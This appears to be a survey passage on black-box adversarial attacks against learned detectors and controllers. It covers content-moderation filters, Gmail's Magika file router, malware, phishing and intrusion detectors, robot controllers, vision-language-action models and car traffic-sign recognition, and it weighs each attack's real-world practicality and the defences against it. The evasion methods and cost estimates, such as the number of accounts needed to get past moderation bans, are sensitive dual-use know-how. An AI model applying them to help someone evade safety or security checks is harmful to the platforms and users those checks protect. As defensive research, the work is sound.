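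Debenedetti and colleagues also tested both versions of RayS on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original version made 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the filter flagged 172 of them. The modified version made 311 queries to reach the same median, and the filter flagged 79. The changes were noticeable and four times as large as in the ImageNet test, but they did not hide what the pictures showed. The filter was probably harder to evade because it accepted only ordinary image files, which ruled out very fine adjustments.

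This is better evidence than most earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial services, which used only three to five pictures because of the expense. However, the service expected customers to send it sexual images and charged the same for every query, so the researchers measured how many flags the attack would cause but not how those flags would affect an attacker on a platform that punishes users for them.

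### Pricing both kinds of query

Those modifications assign almost no cost to unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) presents a framework that accounts for the cost of both kinds. The attacker sets the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. If the two cost the same, the attack searches for the boundary with an ordinary binary search. As the relative cost of flagged queries rises, the attack makes more of its queries on the accepted side and gives more weight to the rare flagged answers.

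Salmani and colleagues added this framework to four attacks and compared the sizes of the resulting changes at the same total cost. When a flagged query cost two or five times as much as an unflagged one, the gains were mostly small. When it cost 100 or 1,000 times as much, adjusting how the attacks estimate directions reduced the change by roughly 40%, and adjusting the boundary search as well usually helped further. With flagged queries costing 1,000 times as much and a total cost equal to that of 250,000 unflagged queries, HopSkipJump's median Euclidean change fell from 23.7 to 12.3 on one ImageNet model and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another.

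In the same test, an attack called CGBA made smaller changes without adjustment (10.0 and 9.7) than HopSkipJump did with adjustment. Adjusting CGBA reduced its changes to 6.2 and 5.6.

At ratios of 10,000 and above, all four adjusted attacks beat Debenedetti and colleagues' modified HopSkipJump, even when only flagged queries counted, the case the earlier attack was designed for. The framework assumes the boundary is nearly flat close to the current picture, and Salmani and colleagues warn that this may not hold for some models. They assigned the prices themselves and did not test the attacks on a platform that penalizes flags.

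### Rate limits, lost accounts and delay

There is little evidence about real prices. Debenedetti and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They based it on rules that two platforms published in 2023. Meta restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while allowing up to 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten.

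This estimate depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. If an account on X can make 2,400 posts a day and survive five to ten violations, the attacker can make 240 to 480 posts per violation in one day, or 1,680 to 3,360 in a week. An attacker in a hurry should therefore value ordinary queries more highly, and a modification designed to avoid flags may not be worth the extra time.

Salmani and colleagues give an example of how unflagged queries can burden an attacker more than flagged ones. Suppose an attack makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. At 2,400 posts a day per account, the unflagged queries would take about 400 accounts to finish in a day, or more than a year on a single account.

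Flags are the main obstacle for attacks that make fewer queries. If a platform banned each account after five to ten flags, altering one picture with HopSkipJump would take 179 to 358 accounts, because 1,789 of its queries are flagged. RayS, with 244 flagged queries, would take 25 to 49. For the commercial filter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that an attacker facing Meta's seven-violation limit would need 25 accounts with the original RayS and 12 with the modified version. An attacker can buy replacement accounts, but neither study measured what they cost. These estimates assume the platform counts violations without recognising that the queries are related.

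A rate limit can stop an attack that needs many queries, even if flags carry no penalty. At 2,400 queries a day, the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed for a typical targeted label-only attack would take about three years. The 148 queries that ADBA typically needed for an untargeted attack on the same network, with the same budget, would take less than a day. Delay also gives the owner time to retrain the model, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter today would still be useful tomorrow.

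## Do these attacks work against learned detectors?

Black-box attacks can get harmful inputs past learned detectors, including some commercial ones. They tend to work less well when the attacker has to produce a real program or network connection rather than just a list of numbers describing one. There is little evidence that criminals use optimised attacks, perhaps because simpler methods often work.

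### How attacking a detector differs

The attacker only wants the detector to pass a harmful input as harmless. The owner also has to worry about blocking harmless inputs, since few people would keep a mail filter that blocked a tenth of their legitimate mail. A detector strict enough to catch nearly every attack may raise too many false alarms to be usable.

The altered input must also still work, which for malware matters more than keeping the change small. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) use the number of altered bytes only as a rough measure of how difficult an attack is.

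A phishing page, which imitates a well-known site to steal passwords, has to get past the detector and then deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested the second step with 470 people. Half of them judged ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones, and the other half judged phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers used four kinds of change to get pages past their own detector. Pages with three of these changes deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did, but people spotted pages with the fourth, added typing errors, more often. Real criminals' pages that had evaded a commercial detector were also easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

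The attacker may never learn what the detector decided. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call such systems "invisible", because an outsider may not know whether, when or why the system reacted. For example, to find out how one commercial phishing detector judged a page, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

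### From numbers to real files and traffic

Many detectors first convert an input into *features*, numbers that summarise it. A *feature-space* attack changes those numbers directly, while a *problem-space* attack changes the actual file or traffic. Feature-space attacks are easier to run in a laboratory, but the resulting numbers may not correspond to any real input.

Suppose a detector describes a network connection by its number of packets, its total bytes and its average packet size. One connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so the average is 500. A feature-space attack could raise the average to 700 without changing the other two numbers, but no real connection can have 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 700. An attacker could reach that average by adding five packets of 1,100 bytes each, but this would raise the count to 15 and the total to 10,500. Researchers call such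 unintended changes *side-effect features*, and they may make the connection look more suspicious.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors for industrial networks, summarises four constraints on problem-space attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues had formalised:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker needs a practical way to make the change.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered input must still do what the attacker wants.
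- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive whatever the system does to the input before the model receives it.
- **Plausibility:** the result must look credible if someone inspects it.

### Malware

Behavioural malware detectors run a program in a *sandbox*, an isolated test computer, and record its API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) built *Tarallo*, which disguises this record by adding harmless calls. It can't remove calls, because the program needs them.

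The same program can behave differently each time it runs, depending on timing, network conditions and other software. A disguise that works on a recording of one run may therefore fail on the next. The researchers tried two versions of the attack, one based on the longest of several recordings and one based on all of them.

| What the researchers tested | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings, up to 20% extra calls | Detector the attacker could inspect | 97–98% of 4,708 samples |
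| Modified programs run again, longest recording, up to 20% extra calls | The same detector | 57% of 800 runs |
| Modified programs run again, all recordings, up to 20% extra calls | The same detector | 75% of 1,120 runs |
| Modified programs run again, both versions | Detector unknown to the attacker | 47–63% of 57 to 309 runs |

Even with full access to the detector, the attack's success rate fell by at least 22 percentage points when it moved from recordings to working programs. Digregorio and colleagues also report a 99% success rate for real programs, but that figure comes from 73 runs, in which the attack could add only a few calls of a few kinds. The number of runs grew as the limit on extra calls loosened. This suggests that the rates leave out programs for which the attack found no solution within the limit, which would make the attack look more successful than it was.

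The last row describes a transfer attack with no queries. The attacker knew only that the target used API calls. The target also examined the details passed with each call, which the attack did not try to optimise. But the target was a poor stand-in for a commercial product. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate its designers recommended, it could not reliably recognise even the original malware. The researchers had to make it so strict that it flagged 10% to 32.5% of harmless programs.

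The modified malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The true figure may be higher, because random differences between runs can be mistaken for changes in behaviour. The success rates count every evasion, whether or not the malware still worked.

Nasr and colleagues tested Magika, a small neural network in Gmail's malware scanner. To save time, Gmail uses Magika to identify each attachment's type and send the file to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF scanner may never receive it. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran the same version, so the researchers could attack it with exact gradients.

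One test used 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 file types. When the files did not have to remain valid, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. In a separate test on seven common formats, where every file had to remain valid, reaching 90% required changing 13 bytes. Keeping the files valid therefore made the attack harder but did not come close to preventing it. So few bytes were enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, regardless of its size.

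The researchers also measured what would happen if Google kept its version private. An attacker who trained one surrogate with the same design succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes. Attacking many surrogates at once worked nearly as well as a direct attack.

Finally, they sent a malicious PDF from one of their own Gmail accounts to another, and it arrived. Besides fooling Magika, they had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed and get it past Gmail's other file-type checks. It arrived without its usual file extension, so some recipients' devices might not have opened it. Google has since changed the system to scramble the bytes with a secret key before classifying them. Against this version, a transfer attacker with 512 surrogates succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with 50 altered bytes.

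### Network intrusion

Network intrusion detectors monitor traffic for signs of an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that their owners do not design them for outsiders to query. Most of the methods in earlier sections therefore lack the query responses they need. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) argue that an attacker could still learn something from indirect signals, such as response times or delayed packets, though frequent probing may itself set off an alarm.

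They also say that transfer attacks often fail on network traffic because the features and the relationships between them vary from one setting to another. In addition, many features are categories, such as protocol type, which an attacker can't change slightly. A small delay may matter too, since much of this analysis happens in real time.

The published attacks that alter real traffic differ mainly in what the attacker needs. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes three:

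| Attack | What it does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' method | Changes packet timing and adds packets | Knowledge of how the detector computes its features, but not of the model |
| DiffuPac | Makes malicious packets blend in with harmless ones | A collection of harmless traffic and a large generative system, but no part of the detector |
| ETA | Changes features that matter to several types of model | Surrogates whose weaknesses the target shares, but no queries |

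Each attack removes the need for access to the detector but adds another demanding requirement. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) argues that the research is often unclear about how an attacker would gather the necessary information. In attacks on live traffic, the attacker also has to choose each change without knowing what later packets will contain, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe.

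Retraining may make a detector even harder to attack, since a weakness the attacker found last month might no longer exist. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring such changes and describes attacks as especially impractical against detectors that keep changing.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) examines a published attack on a related kind of detector, a model that flags improper access to hospital records by insiders. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides one forbidden request among others chosen to make it look normal. When the attacker had the model's parameters and a complete access log, the forbidden request went unflagged 77% of the time, and none of the covering requests were flagged. With 30% of the log, the forbidden request went unflagged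 70% of the time, but only 25% of the covering requests did, so most of them would have drawn attention to the attacker.

Even 30% of the log is probably far more than an insider could see. That would be nearly 25,000 requests a week, whereas Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor seeing 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140. The attacker would also need access to the detection model, which the hospital's IT staff would normally control.

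### Fake faces and phishing pages

Some image detectors decide whether a picture is genuine. Face-recognition services, for example, use *liveness detection* to check that a real person is in front of the camera. Eykholt and colleagues describe how two fraudsters defeated such a system in China in 2018. They used a deepfake app to turn photographs of real people into lifelike images, then fed these into the system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They used the resulting false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

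The fraudsters had no access to the model, so this was a real black-box attack. But they relied on repeated attempts rather than estimating gradients or tracing a decision boundary. The system apparently allowed unlimited attempts without penalty. The case shows that criminals can defeat a detector of faked images, but not how often such attempts succeed.

Other image detectors identify phishing pages by comparing logos or screenshots with those of known brands. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested these detectors on more than 451,000 real phishing pages. Six detectors with updated lists of logos and screenshots still missed an average of 34% of the pages that imitated brands they covered.

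Detectors that caught more phishing pages often raised more false alarms. Phishpedia caught 88% of the phishing pages that imitated brands it covered, but also flagged 16% of legitimate pages. PhishIntention flagged no legitimate pages but caught only 66% of the phishing pages. PhishZoo caught 86% but also flagged 94% of legitimate pages, which makes its detection rate almost meaningless.

Ji and colleagues also analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, or had one in a different colour. Some failures probably had nothing to do with evasion, because the brands had changed their designs. When the researchers altered logos themselves, both visible edits and calculated perturbations could defeat logo-based detectors, and the perturbations transferred from one detector to another. An attacker could therefore use optimisation, but has little reason to do so against a detector that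 already misses a third of ordinary phishing pages.

### Content moderation

Attacks have succeeded against moderation models tested on their own. O-Attack made two leading multimodal models miss nearly all the unsafe pictures it altered, and Debenedetti and colleagues got sexual images past a commercial filter with a few hundred queries per image. On a large platform, though, the model that examines a post may be only one of several obstacles.

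Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that Facebook used against spam and other abuse. The first looks for automated activity, so it tends to block the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as unusually fast posting. Only the fourth checks for prohibited content, such as nudity or hate speech.

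An attacker whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer of the system was responsible. Changing the picture won't help if the system removed the post because of the account. The system may also ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and it can respond differently to the same post at different times. A label-only attack would be hard to run on such unreliable responses, since a single wrong one can send a binary search in the wrong direction.

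However, this description includes no figures for how many attacks the layers stop, and one of the people who wrote it worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. The first three layers also matter less if the attacker prepares a picture using surrogate models and posts it once from a genuine account.

### What real attackers do

The best evidence on criminals' methods comes from a commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain for human analysts to review. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

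All 100 pages seemed to rely on simple tricks. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), and some pages used more than one. None of these requires access to a model or calculating gradients. Some work by causing errors in software that reads text in images, which phishers have been doing for decades.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain, because a finished page rarely shows how its maker produced it. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Analysts would never have received a page from a fully successful attack, because the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence. The results come from one detector in one month, more than four years ago.

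Incident reports also contain little evidence of these attacks. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" found only two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. These counts could be far too low, because victims may not recognise such attacks or may choose not to report them. More recently, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

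Security researchers have shown that more sophisticated attacks can work on commercial products. Eykholt and colleagues took the cases in this table from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems.

| Product | What made an attack possible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's email filter | The filter attached its scores to the emails it scanned | Researchers trained a surrogate on the scores and used it to design emails that could evade the filter |
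| Kaspersky's malware detector | Users could submit file features and receive a verdict | Kaspersky's own researchers trained a surrogate on the verdicts and evaded the detector |
| Clearview AI's face recognition | A server error exposed source code and passwords | Researchers found the leak, which could have let an attacker obtain the model |

The Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases are black-box transfer attacks much like the one Papernot and colleagues demonstrated in 2017. In the Clearview case, the researchers reported a leak but did not carry out an attack. None of the three is evidence of criminal use, but the first two show that an attacker can learn enough from a commercial detector to train a useful surrogate.

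### Is optimisation worth the trouble?

Many practitioners see attacks as business decisions. If blurring a logo gets a phishing page past a detector, a criminal has no reason to pay for a more elaborate attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the optimisation is cheap and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a signature that defenders would easily recognise.

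*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that optimisation can run automatically and on a large scale. Once a tool exists, each further attack may require little work. Suppose a tool takes 300 hours to build and saves half an hour per file compared with altering files by hand. Its builder recovers those hours after 600 files, unless defenders learn to recognise the tool's output first. A criminal who uses someone else's tool may start saving time much sooner.

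A 2021 competition illustrates the trade-off between human effort and queries. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors that returned scores, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, two professional researchers, used the fewest queries but took all 42 days of the contest and relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated much of its work, and Apruzzese and colleagues think its approach required little human effort.

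The contest counted every query against a team's ranking but did not limit submissions, so a team that cared less about its rank could automate its attempts. On a platform that suspends accounts, an attacker might find it harder to make 9,982 queries than to do weeks of skilled work.

Gmail is the clearest case in which optimisation might have been the easier choice for an attacker. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious, but Nasr and colleagues used the published version of Magika, the model that routes Gmail's files to scanners, to send files to the wrong scanner with a standard attack. They present this as a real setting in which an attacker should prefer established adversarial methods to other ways of altering a file. But the attack depended on two unusual conditions: the attacker could download the model, and that one model had a large influence on how files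 were scanned.

Optimised attacks therefore seem rare because simpler ones work, but this does not show that detectors can withstand optimised attacks. If defenders learn to catch blurred logos and other simple tricks, optimisation will become more attractive, particularly to criminals who send enough attacks to spread the cost of a tool across them.

### What a full detection pipeline adds

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers usually attack a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and only 5% used data on malware, phishing or network intrusion.

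Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a harmful input has to pass three checks, each of which misses 30% of such inputs. If the misses are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% get through, but if all three checks miss the same inputs, 30% do. Similar neural networks may miss many of the same inputs, because adversarial examples transfer between them. A fixed rule, such as Gmail's ban on attachments ending in ".exe", gives an attacker no gradient to follow and does not share the networks' weaknesses.

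Adding a component can also make a system weaker if that component decides which other checks to run. Suppose a PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 10%. If an attack makes the system send 90% of malicious PDFs to the wrong scanner, the share it catches falls to

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 10% = 18.5%

The PDF scanner works as well as before, but most malicious PDFs never reach it. An owner could reduce this risk by sending doubtful files to several scanners, but this would take more computation.

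Human reviewers can notice things that a model misses, such as a misspelled company name, but they can examine only a small share of inputs, usually those the model classifies with low confidence. In the phishing study, analysts received 9,174 pages out of hundreds of thousands. An attack that only lowers the detector's confidence may therefore send the page to a person, while one that makes the detector misclassify the page with high confidence avoids review. Checking a random sample of accepted inputs would catch some of these attacks, but the sample would have to be large if successful attacks were rare.

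## Do these attacks work against learned controllers?

Researchers have made learned controllers fail without seeing their parameters. They have done this in simulation, on a small robot and in the board game Go, but the evidence from commercial cars is weaker. In most of the successful cases, the attacker had something an outsider often lacks, such as direct access to the controller's sensor data or a copy of the controller to practise on.

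### How acting in a loop changes the attack

A controller's *policy* is the learned rule that maps an *observation*, such as a camera image and a speed reading, to an action, such as braking. Each action changes the next observation.

Query attacks are difficult to run against learned controllers. An attacker can test a thousand changes to the same photograph on a classifier, but can't put a moving car back where it was to test a second change on the same view. The attacker also has very little time. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated gradients by finite differences for images of 84 by 84 pixels, which takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 per image. Against a controller that makes 20 decisions a second, the attack would need more than 280,000 queries a second. Testing only the pixels most likely to matter reduced the number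 to between about 1,200 and 6,100 per image, but the researchers still classed the attack as too slow to run in real time.

An attacker who can query a copy of the controller beforehand can avoid both problems. Xiao and colleagues estimated gradients on early frames, averaged them into a single change, and added it to every later frame. In the video game Pong, the first 10 frames were enough for a strong attack. In the driving game Enduro, using the first 160 frames worked better than using 10 or 60.

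The loop can also help the attacker, because errors can accumulate. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a false observation turns it one degree off course. It will be 17 centimetres off its line after one second and 1.7 metres off after ten, enough to put part of the car in the next lane. Normally the controller would steer back well before then, so a single bad frame may do no harm, but an attacker who alters every frame can keep preventing the correction.

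### Changing the data or changing the scene

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks on a controller's observations from attacks on its environment's dynamics. An attack on observations changes only what the controller receives, while an attack on dynamics changes how the environment behaves, for example by altering the speed of nearby vehicles or the effect of turning the wheel.

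Changing sensor data directly requires access to the system. Xiao and colleagues suggest an attacker could gain it through malicious image-processing software or by interfering with a wireless link between a robot and its computer. A sticker on a road sign requires no such access, but it has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, and the camera may not pick up its fine details.

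Xiao and colleagues also tested attacks on dynamics in simulation. They changed a robot's mass distribution, or a road's friction and bumps, by up to 10%, trying to force the robot or car into a chosen bad state, such as a hopping robot turned upside down. A trained search brought the hopping robot almost exactly to the chosen state, at a distance of 0.0017, compared with 1.89 for random search. In the driving simulator, the trained search was only slightly better, at 22.75 compared with 25.02 for random search. This kind of attack needs no access to the deployed controller's software, but finding the right change requires running the controller many times under different conditions.

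### Transfer between game-playing policies

The first evidence that attacks transfer between controllers came from video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies for four Atari games with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. They used the fast gradient sign method on one policy and applied the resulting changes to another policy's inputs.

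The attacks worked best when the attacker had full access to the target, less well when the attacker used a surrogate trained with the same algorithm from different random starting values, and least well when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they significantly reduced the target's score in most games. The attacker needed access to the game to train a surrogate.

With full access to the model, attackers often cut the controller's score by half or more by changing each pixel by at most 0.001, although an ordinary image file would round away changes that small.

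Xiao and colleagues later recorded a target's responses to many observations, trained a surrogate policy to reproduce them, and attacked the surrogate. In a driving simulator, the changes found this way did more damage to the target than changes transferred from an independently trained policy. But the surrogate learned from the numerical value that the target assigned to each possible action, which the owner of a deployed vehicle would have little reason to reveal.

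### An attack built from recordings

Recordings of a controller behaving normally may be much easier to get, since researchers and companies sometimes release them to help others train robots. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such recordings are enough to plan an attack. They targeted controllers trained with *safe reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns to collect reward while keeping safety violations below a limit.

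For each target, the attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and never queried the target. The attacker could also practise in an environment that matched the target's task and gave the same rewards. From these, the attacker trained three models:

- **A constraint score, ĉ.** This learned to give low scores to situations found in the safe recordings and high scores to situations that the attacker's own policy got into.
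- **A surrogate policy, π.** This was the attacker's own policy, which learned the task while trying to avoid situations with high constraint scores.
- **A dynamics model, f.** This learned from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.

At each step, the attacker looked for a change δ within the budget that made this quantity as large as possible:

ĉ( f( o, π(o + δ) ) )

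Here o is the true observation. Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second and is travelling at 1.4. If the attacker lowers the speed reading to 1.2, the surrogate accelerates, and the dynamics model predicts a speed of 1.6 at the next step. The safe recordings contain hardly any speeds that high, so the constraint score rises. The attacker can follow the gradient through all three models, then send the altered reading to the real controller, hoping it will respond as the surrogate did. Each search took 25 gradient steps and used only the attacker's own models.

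Fan and colleagues attacked one controller in each of four simulated tasks, two with cars and two with drones. They also attacked one controller on a map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The table shows the average number of steps per episode that broke a safety rule. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps in the first four tasks and up to 1,001 in MetaDrive.

| Task | Safety rule | No attack | Attack with the largest budget |
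|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Stay within side boundaries | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | Stay in a corridor and under a speed limit | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | Stay within side boundaries | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | Stay in a corridor and under a speed limit | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | Stay under 10 km/h | 0.01 | 11.93 |

An owner who monitored only how well the controller did its task could miss the attack. On MetaDrive, the average reward was 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 with one.

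The attack was tested in 15 conditions, with three budgets per task, and in 12 of them it caused more violations than every baseline with the same access. In the simulations, however, those baselines were only random changes, which are a weak standard. In seven of the 12, the attack also caused more violations than two methods that used the target's internal estimates of future reward and safety cost. The three failures were on CarRun with the smallest budget and on DroneRun with the two smallest budgets. On DroneRun with a budget of 0.10, random changes caused about twice as many violations as the attack.

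The attack can also work with recordings from a controller other than the target. Fan and colleagues trained more controllers for the four car and drone tasks and compared attacks based on the target's own recordings with attacks based on another controller's. In 33 comparisons, the attack beat random changes 25 times with another controller's recordings and 19 times with the target's own, so an owner can't prevent the attack just by keeping one controller's recordings private. The rate of 19 out of 33 is also much lower than the main result of 12 out of 15, which probably makes the attack look more reliable than it is.

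### The test on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Its controller received 130 numbers. An image encoder computed 128 of them from the camera picture, and the other two were the robot's forward speed and turning rate. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.1.

| Change to the observations | Access to the target's parameters | Runs that left the track |
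|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 |
| Random | None | 0 of 5 |
| Two older attacks, using the surrogate | None | 10 of 25 |
| Recording-based attack | None | 17 of 19 |
| Recording-based attack, using the target's gradients | Full | 5 of 5 |

This evidence is stronger than the simulations in one respect, because the older attacks used the same surrogate as the recording-based attack and are harder to beat than random noise. The older attacks tried to change the robot's action as much as possible, whether or not the new action was dangerous. The recording-based attack did better, which suggests that the constraint score helped it find dangerous actions.

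In Fan and colleagues' study, the attacker altered the numbers the robot had computed from the camera picture and did not try to fool the camera. A real attacker would therefore need to read and rewrite the controller's observations at every step. Someone with that much access could replace the observations completely, so small changes are mainly useful for avoiding checks that would reject implausible readings. The attacker would also need a practice environment that closely matches the real one. The study did not test the attack on a robot or surroundings that behave differently from those the attacker trained on.

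### Defences for the robot controllers

Fan and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on three of the simulated tasks. Some controllers were trained on altered observations, and others were trained with a *smoothness penalty*, which discourages large changes in action when the observation changes slightly. The table again gives the average number of steps per episode that broke a safety rule, with a budget of 0.10. Ranges cover different versions of a defence.

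| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Practice on attacked observations | 65.1–66.6 | 29.1–43.2 | 108.2–210.3 |
| Practice on random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.8–56.1 | 9.9–15.3 | 0.0–28.6 |

Training on altered observations helped on CarCircle but hurt on DroneRun. The smoothness penalty helped on every task, and its best version nearly eliminated violations on two of them. But it also made the controllers perform worse. On DroneRun, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and the researchers left one version out of the results for that task because it earned almost no reward.

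A wider safety margin can also help. Some CarRun controllers drove more slowly and earned 721 to 794 in reward instead of 853. They broke no safety rules at attack budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, they had 29 to 68 violations per episode, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller.

The other approach was to add noise or mix random behaviour into the recordings before releasing them. On DroneCircle this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 conditions, but it made the recordings much less useful to legitimate users. A controller trained to imitate the altered recordings earned a reward of at most 387, compared with 740 for one trained on clean recordings. On DroneRun, altering the recordings sometimes made the attack many times stronger.

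### Patches that mislead robots

Other researchers try to attack without access to the sensor data by putting a printed pattern, or *patch*, in the camera's view. The attacker prepares the patch in advance, so the speed of the control loop matters less. Recent work concentrates on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes itself as the first investigation of black-box transfer against these models in real-world settings.

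*VLA-Hijack* (2026) argues that such models must locate the robot's own arm in the picture before planning a movement. Its patch draws the model's attention away from the real arm and imitates another one. Across 12 target models, the average failure rate was 63.68%, compared with 18% to 21% for earlier transferable attacks. Some robots fail without any attack, so the patch may not have caused all of those failures, but the low rates for the earlier attacks suggest it caused most of them.

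*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that patches may transfer less well when the surrogate and target have different designs or represent movements differently. Its black-box method instead estimates the best change from the target's predicted actions, which the attacker must be able to see. By contrast, *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) assumes that the attacker has no robot model, only the public vision-language model that the target's developers built on.

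### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Traffic-sign recognition is the best-known physical target. It doesn't control the car by itself, but a driver or an automated system may act on its output. In 2019, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove one commercial car past altered speed-limit signs at 30 to 70 km/h (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*). About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. Most of these signs made it report a wrong speed limit, but the researchers also counted cases in which its recognition system froze for about a minute.

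That rate applies only to selected signs. The researchers started with about 1,500 designs, showed them on a television screen to a camera and a second classifier, and kept about 100 that nearly always worked. They picked the most promising of these by hand before printing any.

A broader test gave much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car, and tested them on four recent vehicle models from popular brands. They built each attack on two surrogate models. Two of the vehicle models recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, vehicle and sign.

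Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred to other laboratory models 51.6% of the time on average. Every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. Both successes were stop-sign attacks on the same vehicle model. One used an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, never worked. Laboratory transfer rates therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on a particular car.

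### Why it matters that cars remember signs

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to each parked vehicle for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four vehicle models still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

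Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p at each of m moments, and that the moments are independent. The probabilities are then

hiding a sign throughout = pᵐ

making a false sign appear at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 moments, it will hide the sign throughout only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An attack with the same chance of creating a false sign is almost certain to do so at least once. Even if that chance were only 10% at each moment, a false sign would appear at least once 88% of the time.

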